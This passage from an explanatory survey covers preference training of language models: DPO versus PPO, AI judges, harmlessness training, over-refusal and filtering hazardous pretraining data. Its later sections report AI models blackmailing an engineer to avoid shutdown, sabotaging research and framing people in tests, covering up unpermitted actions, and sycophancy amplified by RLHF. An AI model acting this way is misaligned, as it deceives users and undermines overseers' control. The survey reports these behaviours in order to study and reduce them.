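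The contrast can help even when neither answer is especially good. The delta-learning approach depends on the gap in quality between the two. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes answers that were no longer useful as demonstrations but became useful again when paired with much worse ones. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 data, says that the preferred answers come from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training a model with 8 billion parameters on comparisons, using no model larger than 3 billion to write or judge the answers. The results were nearly as good as those from a recipe that relied on much stronger models.

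SFT now contributes more than it did in InstructGPT. *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's open recipe, uses 9 million SFT examples from public datasets, many with answers that other models wrote. Its final RLHF stage still clearly improved open-ended answers. On Arena-Hard v2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, the model's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Comparisons are most worth collecting for tasks like these, where people can recognise a good answer but can't easily specify what makes it good.

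### PPO or DPO?

PPO is expensive and often unstable. It needs a reward model and a value function besides the policy, and the policy has to generate answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues devised direct preference optimization (DPO) to avoid this. They start from the InstructGPT objective without its pretraining term. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

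$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The best policy thus takes the starting model's probabilities and scales them up for answers with a high reward. It is impractical to compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

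$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss for training the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly. It gives each answer the score

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

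and compares the scores of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

This is the same loss as before, except that an answer's score now measures how much more probable the answer is under the policy than under the starting model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and training makes frog story A twice as probable and story B half as probable. The scores become 0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to 0.63.

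The first comparisons of the two methods gave conflicting results. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of at most 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used identical data for both methods and found PPO ahead by an average of 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness.

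A later experiment suggests that how recently the answers were written matters more than the choice of formula. Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of answers that some model wrote before training began. PPO is online and trains on answers that the current policy has just written. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two factors by running DPO both ways. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from real users and scored the answers with an existing reward model. For DPO, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. They also ran GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an online method similar to PPO that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

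| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| DPO, answers written before training | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO, answers from a copy updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| DPO, answers from the current policy | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO, answers from the current policy | 75.2% | 59.1 |

These figures used GPT-4 as the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, the scores were lower and GRPO led on Arena-Hard, but offline DPO still scored lowest of the trained models. Fresh answers probably help because they contain the policy's current faults, while old answers may contain faults it no longer has.

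Offline DPO suits a team that already has labelled pairs but little computing power. Online training is likely to give better results where a reward model or an AI judge can score new answers during training. DPO with an update every ten steps is a good compromise because it did almost as well as fully online DPO and lets many machines generate answers in parallel.

DPO can still make a model less accurate. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After plain DPO, the model was less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT model it started from. The developers fixed this by switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts. The same recipe had not caused this problem in a model without separate experts.

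### Human or AI judges?

AI judges are cheap and fast enough to score answers throughout an online run. On simple measures, they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, judge answers to questions from an engineering forum and a cooking forum. The model agreed with individual annotators 62–78% of the time on engineering and 62–80% on cooking. On average, the annotators agreed with each other 69.3% of the time on engineering and 77.2% on cooking.

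Human and AI judges are not interchangeable, even when they agree equally often. Disagreements between people partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but an AI judge with a steady bias makes the same mistake every time, and training can amplify it. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise.

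A good benchmark score does not guarantee that a model will label training data well. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that a specialised 8B reward model beat a general-purpose Qwen3 model on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, but that models trained on the reward model's labels were much worse than those trained on Qwen3's. The only reliable way to test a labelling model is to train on its labels and have people compare the results.

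Many projects combine human and AI annotation. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI annotators followed the same written guidelines as the human ones, and each prompt to the AI included up to eight similar comparisons with trusted labels. In this approach, people write the guidelines and carefully judge a small set of comparisons, and AI uses both to label the rest.

Some projects go further and use no judge for part of their data. For about half of Olmo 3's DPO pairs, the developers assumed that the stronger model's answer was better, while GPT-4.1 judged most of the others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7B model's rate of agreement with users' mistaken opinions more than doubled during DPO, and that later reinforcement learning with checkable rewards did not undo this. Training on only the unjudged pairs produced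 more of this agreement than training on only the GPT-judged ones. The effect was unintended, so a team that builds its pairs by rule should test for behaviour that the rule does not mention.

### What developers do now

*Rufus-Air* notes that most developers say little about their post-training, so the evidence comes from the few that publish their methods. *Rufus-Air* and *Olmo 3* give useful detail, as do *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

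| Model | Source of the preferences | Training method | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Reward model trained on new human rankings | PPO | Last, after SFT |
| *Olmo 3* | Model strength and GPT-4.1 | DPO | Between SFT and RL with checkable rewards |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Reward model trained on human comparisons | GRPO | During the main RL stage, then again near the end |
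| *Rufus-Air* | AI judge, no new human labels | RL | Last of eight stages |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The model itself, following rubrics, with few human labels | GRPO | While training specialist models, which are later merged into one |

These recipes rely less on preferences than InstructGPT did. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria into essential, important and optional points, plus pitfalls, and gives each a weight. For the frog story, an essential point might be that the frog reaches ancient Greece, and a pitfall might be replying in English. Checking a story against such a list is a narrower task than deciding which story is better.

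Rubrics suit requests with several constraints, which were hard for InstructGPT. In *Rufus-Air*, a stage of reinforcement learning with a rubric-based judge, run before the RLHF stage, raised the model's score from 31.1 to 55.8 on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation.

Many reward models are now generative, meaning that they write out an assessment before giving a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models handled unfamiliar answers better than Bradley–Terry models, which lowers the risk of reward hacking. NVIDIA trains its own generative reward models on human comparisons, largely from public datasets, and for *Nemotron 3 Super* it also gave the reward model written principles to follow. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes comparing every pair of answers that the policy writes for a prompt, with a bonus for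 answers that are both good and short to counteract a tendency for answers to grow longer during training.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the InstructGPT design. For tasks with no simple way to check an answer, the policy grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this works better than a conventional reward model and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Its description of the method does not include how much each part contributes. Letting a model grade its own work is also risky, because it may overlook the same faults in grading that it makes in writing.

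Developers also order the training stages to limit reward hacking. *Rufus-Air* puts RLHF last because an open-ended preference score is the easiest reward to exploit, and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it. Tests and exact checks are harder to exploit, and some researchers who use them drop the KL penalty, as in the work on Nemotron 3.5 Super. Dropping it is a bad idea in a preference stage, where the reward is only a prediction of what people would like.

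## Training a model to avoid harm

InstructGPT's training made it much better at doing what users asked, even when they asked for abusive text. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings, some of which invite toxic continuations. GPT-3 and InstructGPT continued each opening, and an automatic tool scored the results for toxicity.

| Instruction before the opening | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
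|---|---|
| Be safe and respectful | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | No advantage |
| Be toxic | Much more toxic |

A model that had learned to avoid harm would have been less toxic in all three cases. InstructGPT's toxicity depended on the instruction, so it had learned to follow instructions rather than to avoid harm. Human raters confirmed the results for the respectful instruction and no instruction.

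The training data explains this. The labellers had put helpfulness first, so the reward model learned little about penalising toxic answers to users who wanted them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training.

A low toxicity score can also be misleading. The SFT version of the model was the least toxic, but its continuations fitted the openings worst and labellers liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken replies.

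InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests that use pairs of sentences to detect stereotypes. *Aligning to What?* reports a similar result for Llama 3 8B after three kinds of preference training, including DPO. The researchers tested for open and covert bias against African Americans, and in most cases the training left the bias about the same or made it worse. They suggest that preference training works poorly for an aim as vague as harmlessness. If a particular harm matters, the comparisons should include cases where it could occur.

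### Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected two sets of human comparisons. Paid workers held open-ended conversations with language models, most of them with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each step. For the helpfulness set, the workers asked for help with tasks such as editing a document or discussing a plan, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. In training, that reply counted as the worse of the two.

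The two sets conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, regularly preferring the wrong reply. If helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated, it would have been right about half the time. A model trained on helpfulness alone, for instance, would tend to favour a detailed plan for the robbery.

Training one reward model on both sets largely solved this problem. The reward model learned to favour useful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger reward models did better on both sets at once, and their results depended less on the exact mix of data. Language models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than those trained on both sets, which were still very helpful.

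Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so no one wrote down the boundary between the two, and moving it would have required new comparisons.

### Written principles and reasons

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in December 2022, uses a written standard for harmlessness. A language model compares two answers using a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. Its choices replace human comparisons of harmlessness, but people still compare answers for helpfulness. Developers can change the standard by rewriting a principle and having the model compare the answers again.

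OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from late 2024, teaches the model the written safety policy and trains it to work out which rules apply before it answers. A rule may cover a new request even if nothing in the training data resembles that request.

Anthropic has since tried to teach the reasons behind good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe training based on the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model. The constitution is a document about how Claude should behave and why. One of their datasets, called "difficult advice", consists of chats in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks what to do. Claude wrote the data in several steps:

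1. It drafted a user's request based on one section of the constitution.
2. It reviewed the request and improved it.
3. It answered, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
4. It reread the whole chat alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

These methods need different data:

| Method | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human harmlessness comparisons | Conversations in which people provoke the model and compare its replies | Slow to collect, and the standard is unwritten |
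| Principles with an AI judge | A list of principles, a set of prompts and a capable judge | The judge repeats its own errors |
| Training on policies | Detailed rules, and examples of reasoning that applies them | The rules may not cover a new case |
| Training on reasons | A statement of values, and answers that explain a choice | The answers need careful rewriting |

### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so a safety score means little on its own. Developers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A good test includes requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

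Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses all the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It would then refuse about ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

The way developers collect harmlessness data can encourage over-refusal. Workers in Bai and colleagues' study kept choosing the more harmful reply, so their conversations became increasingly harmful. Bai and colleagues say that this explored bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Such data contains many replies to avoid and few examples of a delicate request handled well, which makes a flat refusal an easy way to get a high reward.

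Bai and colleagues also tried detecting requests that were unlike the ordinary ones in their data. This let them reject most strange or harmful requests using few or no harmful examples. But many strange requests are harmless, so a product that relied on this method alone would refuse people with unusual needs.

One remedy for needless refusals is to train the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, with comparisons that favour a full answer. Another is to train it to give partial answers, as well as full answers and refusals. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a refusal leaves that person at risk. A safe partial answer names the combinations to avoid and explains what to do after an accident, but leaves out anything that would help someone make a toxic gas on purpose.

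OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025 and called it safe completion. The reward depends on the answer, not on whether the request is classified as safe or unsafe. Unsafe answers lose reward according to how serious the harm could be, and safe answers get more reward the more helpful they are. A partial answer, or a refusal that suggests a safe alternative, can therefore score higher than a flat refusal.

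### How far the training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas where they acted as agents, using tools instead of only chatting. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In unfamiliar settings, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

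They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
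| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though the situations were very similar to the test. Examples that also gave the reasons helped much more. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no action to take, yet this data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a lot, and the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the final rewriting step.

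Training on dilemmas similar to the test also made the test less informative. It reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve results on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. The model trained on the advice data scored best overall on that audit. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training data, however, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

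In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Ordinary harmlessness training also carried over somewhat better when it included more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model did not need.

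Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also found that fixes can generalise. They had AI agents design training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already understood all ten failures well enough to have built benchmarks for them.

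Training is less likely to prevent failures nobody has anticipated. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

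Lindsey's assessment is a better guide than Kutasov and colleagues' study to how a new model will behave in use. It dates from December 2026, seven months after the study, and takes account of real incidents. The study's figures come mainly from older models and a few scripted tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests would miss. Their results are still useful for choosing training data. Anyone checking whether such training has worked should use situations that look nothing like the training examples.

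### Refusing is different from not knowing

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in its parameters.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) shows how small a change can be enough to stop a model from giving unsafe answers. The researchers took the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 and trained only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They trained this layer to imitate Llama 2 Chat, the version that Meta had tuned as an assistant. Before this training, the base model gave unsafe answers to 66% of a set of harmful questions. With its new last layer it gave none, the same as Llama 2 Chat.

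The earlier layers did not change, so the new behaviour did not require removing any facts from them. Meta's training did change those layers, and the experiment can't rule out that it removed something. Other abilities depended more on the earlier layers. On maths word problems, the new last layer raised accuracy from 3.7% to 14.0%, while Llama 2 Chat reached 23.0%.

Some developers try to go further with "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

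### Removing the material from the training data

A more reliable way to keep a model ignorant is to leave the material out of its training data. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor how people use them or recall the copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons.

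The full filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspect words. This flags 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and the rest are kept without further review. A small classifier then selects which flagged documents to remove, so that a harmless biology article can stay in. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the language model. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document.

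Measuring the effect took some care. O'Brien and colleagues used a public benchmark of four-option questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They trained their models only until they reached about 50% on it, and guessing gives 25%. But always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so a score of 50% may reflect very little knowledge. They therefore made two stricter versions:

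- One drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered model, as intended.
- The other has the model rate each answer separately, so that it can't compare the options. Here the filtered models did no better than chance.

Filtering caused no noticeable loss in common-sense reasoning, reading or knowledge of other subjects. The filtered models did not regain the removed knowledge after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, and they resisted learning it even from a large amount of text on the subject. This suggests that the facts were really missing. Adding deliberately false documents about the subject did not help, and often raised the models' scores on the benchmark.

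Filtering does not stop a model from using facts that someone supplies. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could use this to its advantage by letting trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, connect the model to a database of sensitive material while denying that access to everyone else.

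Filtering also requires developers to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and a broad filter removes knowledge that legitimate users need. Filtering is poorly suited to harms that require no special knowledge, such as insults.

A recent open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot illustrates that skills are harder to filter out than facts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model's parameters.

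| Model | Score on a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% |
| Its predecessor | 33% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but it still scored far higher than its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their post-training. K3.1 Pro's included much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot therefore probably removed the material only from the later stages of training, which would leave whatever the base model had already learned. Practice at ordinary programming may also have made the new model better at hacking, because the two use many of the same skills.

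## Why preference training changes conduct cheaply and adds few facts

If a developer leaves a subject out of the pretraining text, preference training is unlikely to teach it to the model. Yet preference training helped turn GPT-3 into a useful assistant for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, because it mostly makes some answers the model could already give more likely and others less likely. That takes little information, which people can supply without knowing many facts.

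### How far a reward can move an answer

As in the derivation of DPO, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales. The rescaling cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)/\beta}$$

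Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ the best policy.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Poni Province gives the right answer, Gaoua, 10% of the time, "Boulounga" 60% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 30%. The reward model scores Gaoua 2 points above every wrong answer, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then raises the odds of Gaoua against any wrong answer by a factor of $e^{2/0.5}=e^4\approx55$. Gaoua goes from one-sixth as likely as Boulounga to about nine times as likely, with a probability of 86%. The training only promoted an answer that the model was already giving, although the change in its default answer could make it look as if it had learned the capital.

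Now suppose the model starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering Gaoua. The same factor of 55 raises this to about one in 18 million, and no user would notice the difference. The table gives some cases in between. "Samples needed" is the number of answers needed for a 95% chance that at least one is right.

| Right answer's starting probability | Samples needed | Probability after training | Samples needed after training |
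|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 86% | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 36% | 7 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 5% | 57 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1 in 18,000 | about 55,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 in 18 million | about 55 million |

Even these figures are too optimistic for the rarest answers, because the formula describes an ideal end point. PPO moves towards it by sampling answers and scoring them, so it can't reward an answer that the policy never writes. InstructGPT's policy wrote about eight answers per prompt. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of being Gaoua, Gaoua would appear among those eight in about one training run in 125 million.

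This sampling limit often matters more than the KL penalty. InstructGPT's $\beta$ was only 0.02. At that value, a reward gap of about 0.4 would in theory make a one-in-a-billion answer as likely as one that started at 60%. Dropping the penalty altogether removes the theoretical limit, but training still can't reward an answer until the policy generates it.

Conduct is much easier to move. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result for any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreeing with the user. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers to a prompt have the trait, the best policy changes that share by

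$$\Delta p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the trait, $m_0$ the average over answers without it, and $Z$ the average over all answers. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when half of the answers have the trait, and close to zero when almost none or almost all of them do. Many kinds of conduct start well away from zero. GPT-3, for example, already answered the question about a short program about half the time. A fact that a model has not learned starts very close to zero.

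Conduct also carries over from one kind of request to another. InstructGPT, for example, followed instructions in French after training almost entirely in English. Learning one fact doesn't teach a model unrelated ones, so rewarding the answer "Gaoua" doesn't teach it the capital of the next province. Reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve recall in general, but only of facts already stored in the parameters.

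### Can preference training extend a model at all?

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) state formally that RLHF does not in itself give a model reasoning abilities beyond those of its base model. They define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. The best policy is a re-weighted version of the starting model, so an answer to which the starting model gives zero probability will still have zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

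The argument is valid, but the definition makes it almost empty. A language model computes its probabilities with a function called softmax, whose outputs are always above zero. Every possible string therefore has some probability, and by this definition every model can already answer every question. Even an untrained model that chose at random from 100,000 tokens would write a given three-token answer with a probability of $10^{-15}$. RLHF can't add to such a model's capacity, but neither can pretraining. (Some sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, which does produce true zeros, but the limit then depends on a setting that the user can change.)

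A better test is whether the model produces the answer within a realistic number of samples. By that test, preference training can extend what a model can do. In the table above, an answer with a starting probability of 1% takes 299 samples to find before training and seven afterwards, which is a large gain for a user who sees only one or two answers. An answer that starts at one in a billion still takes too many samples to find, even after training.

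Offline DPO is a partial exception because it can train on answers that the policy would never have written. If someone makes "Gaoua" the preferred answer in a pair, the model trains on that name, however unlikely it was to generate it. The DPO formula would also allow the model to learn the fact. With $\beta=0.1$, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 50% gives it a score of about 2, which is not extreme.

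DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, and training can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less probable, without making the preferred one more probable. Lv and colleagues report that DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Training on a preference pair is therefore an unreliable way to teach a new fact, even when the preferred answer contains it.

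### How much information the comparisons contain

Counting bits also shows the limit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A ranking of $K$ answers picks out one of $K!$ possible orders, so it holds at most $\log_2 K!$ bits, which is about 4.6 for four answers and 18.5 for nine. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Assuming no ties, their rankings held at most 151,000 bits if every prompt had four answers and 609,000 if every prompt had nine. That is 19 to 76 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

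The useful amount of information is smaller because the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If they share a preference but make independent mistakes in reporting it, each labeller is wrong in about 16% of comparisons. A single comparison then gives about 0.36 bits of information about the shared preference, instead of one bit.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 could store about three bits for every token of its pretraining text. At that rate, InstructGPT's rankings carried as much information as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel. By the same estimate, GPT-4 was pretrained on about ten trillion tokens.

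This ceiling does not by itself rule out learning facts, since 76 kilobytes could hold about 70,000 birthdays at roughly 8.5 bits each. But the labellers mostly judged the quality of stories, summaries and other responses to customers' requests. A ranking can convey a fact only if one of the answers states it and the labeller ranks that answer higher because it is true.

Some information also reached InstructGPT by other routes:

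- The labellers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and written text can state facts directly. If the answers averaged 100 tokens and each token held two bits of new information, the demonstrations came to about 325 kilobytes, several times as much as the rankings.
- The reward model had its own knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues built it from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, which they had also fine-tuned on public datasets such as question answering and reading comprehension. It could in principle give a true answer a higher score on a subject that no labeller had judged.
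- The reinforcement learning step included more pretraining text.

The reward model was probably a poor source of new facts. It was about a thirtieth the size of the largest policy it was used to train, so it is unlikely to have contained many facts that the policy lacked. A reward model that is larger than the policy, or that can look things up, could add more.

The scores in the reinforcement learning step also hold little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) contrasts them with supervised training, where the model can learn from every token of a written answer. Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole answer one score, so the information per answer stays about the same however long the answer is. When answers are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised training.

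In one of the experiments, a model was trained on about 10,000 maths problems and wrote 32 answers to each. Marking an answer right or wrong gives one bit, so the whole run supplied 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Thinking Machines uses the same method to estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, received 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million answers, or about 660 kilobytes.

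The experiments tested this estimate with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The smallest version for Llama-3.1-8B adds about 3 million parameters to the model's 8 billion. With reinforcement learning, it learned maths as well as a model with all its parameters trained. In supervised training, small LoRA versions fell behind on large datasets, apparently because they lacked the capacity to store more. The reinforcement learning runs used checkable rewards instead of human preferences, and the estimate assumes one bit per answer, but the result fits the idea that reinforcement learning gives a model little new information to store.

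A pass-or-fail score holds even less information when the model almost always fails. The average amount is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. This is 0.47 bits when the model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.00000003 bits when it is right one time in a billion. A sentence that states the answer is far more informative in the second case: a model that gave "Gaoua" a one-in-a-billion chance gets about 30 bits from seeing it written down. *Bits per sample*, an essay on the efficiency of the two methods, similarly notes that reinforcement learning yields much less information per sample than supervised learning for most of training.

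*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning puzzling, given numbers like these. Part of the explanation is that selecting a behaviour takes much less information than building one. If a base model already has sixteen ways to respond to a question, four bits are enough to pick the best, however complicated it is. Selecting among them can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

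### What the judges cannot check

The reward gap of 2 in the Poni Province example depends on people recognising the right answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer the right answer to a wrong one in a share $q$ of comparisons, the gap between the scores should settle at $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. For a gap of 2, people must pick the right answer 88% of the time. The table shows how likely the model is to answer "Gaoua" after training if people pick the right answer less often, with a starting probability of 10% and $\beta=0.5$ as before.

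| How often people prefer the right answer | Reward gap | Gaoua's probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.0 | 86% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 40% | −0.4 | 5% |

Labellers are least able to help with rare facts, which are also the ones a model is most likely to lack. Few people know the provincial capitals of Burkina Faso, for example, and a labeller with hundreds of comparisons to get through may not look them up. If the right and wrong answers sound equally plausible, the labeller has to guess, and the training teaches the model nothing about the capital. If the wrong answer is more detailed or sounds more confident, labellers may prefer it, and the training then makes the right answer rarer.

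They can favour agreement over truth for similar reasons. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as endorsing a false belief. Shapira and colleagues trace it through both stages of RLHF. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the policy then agrees more often. In their experiments, higher rewards for agreement were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. Their formula also implies that if a model almost never endorses a particular false belief, training will hardly change how it responds to that belief, so the facts a model knows best are the safest. Lambert gives an extreme case from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it told a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

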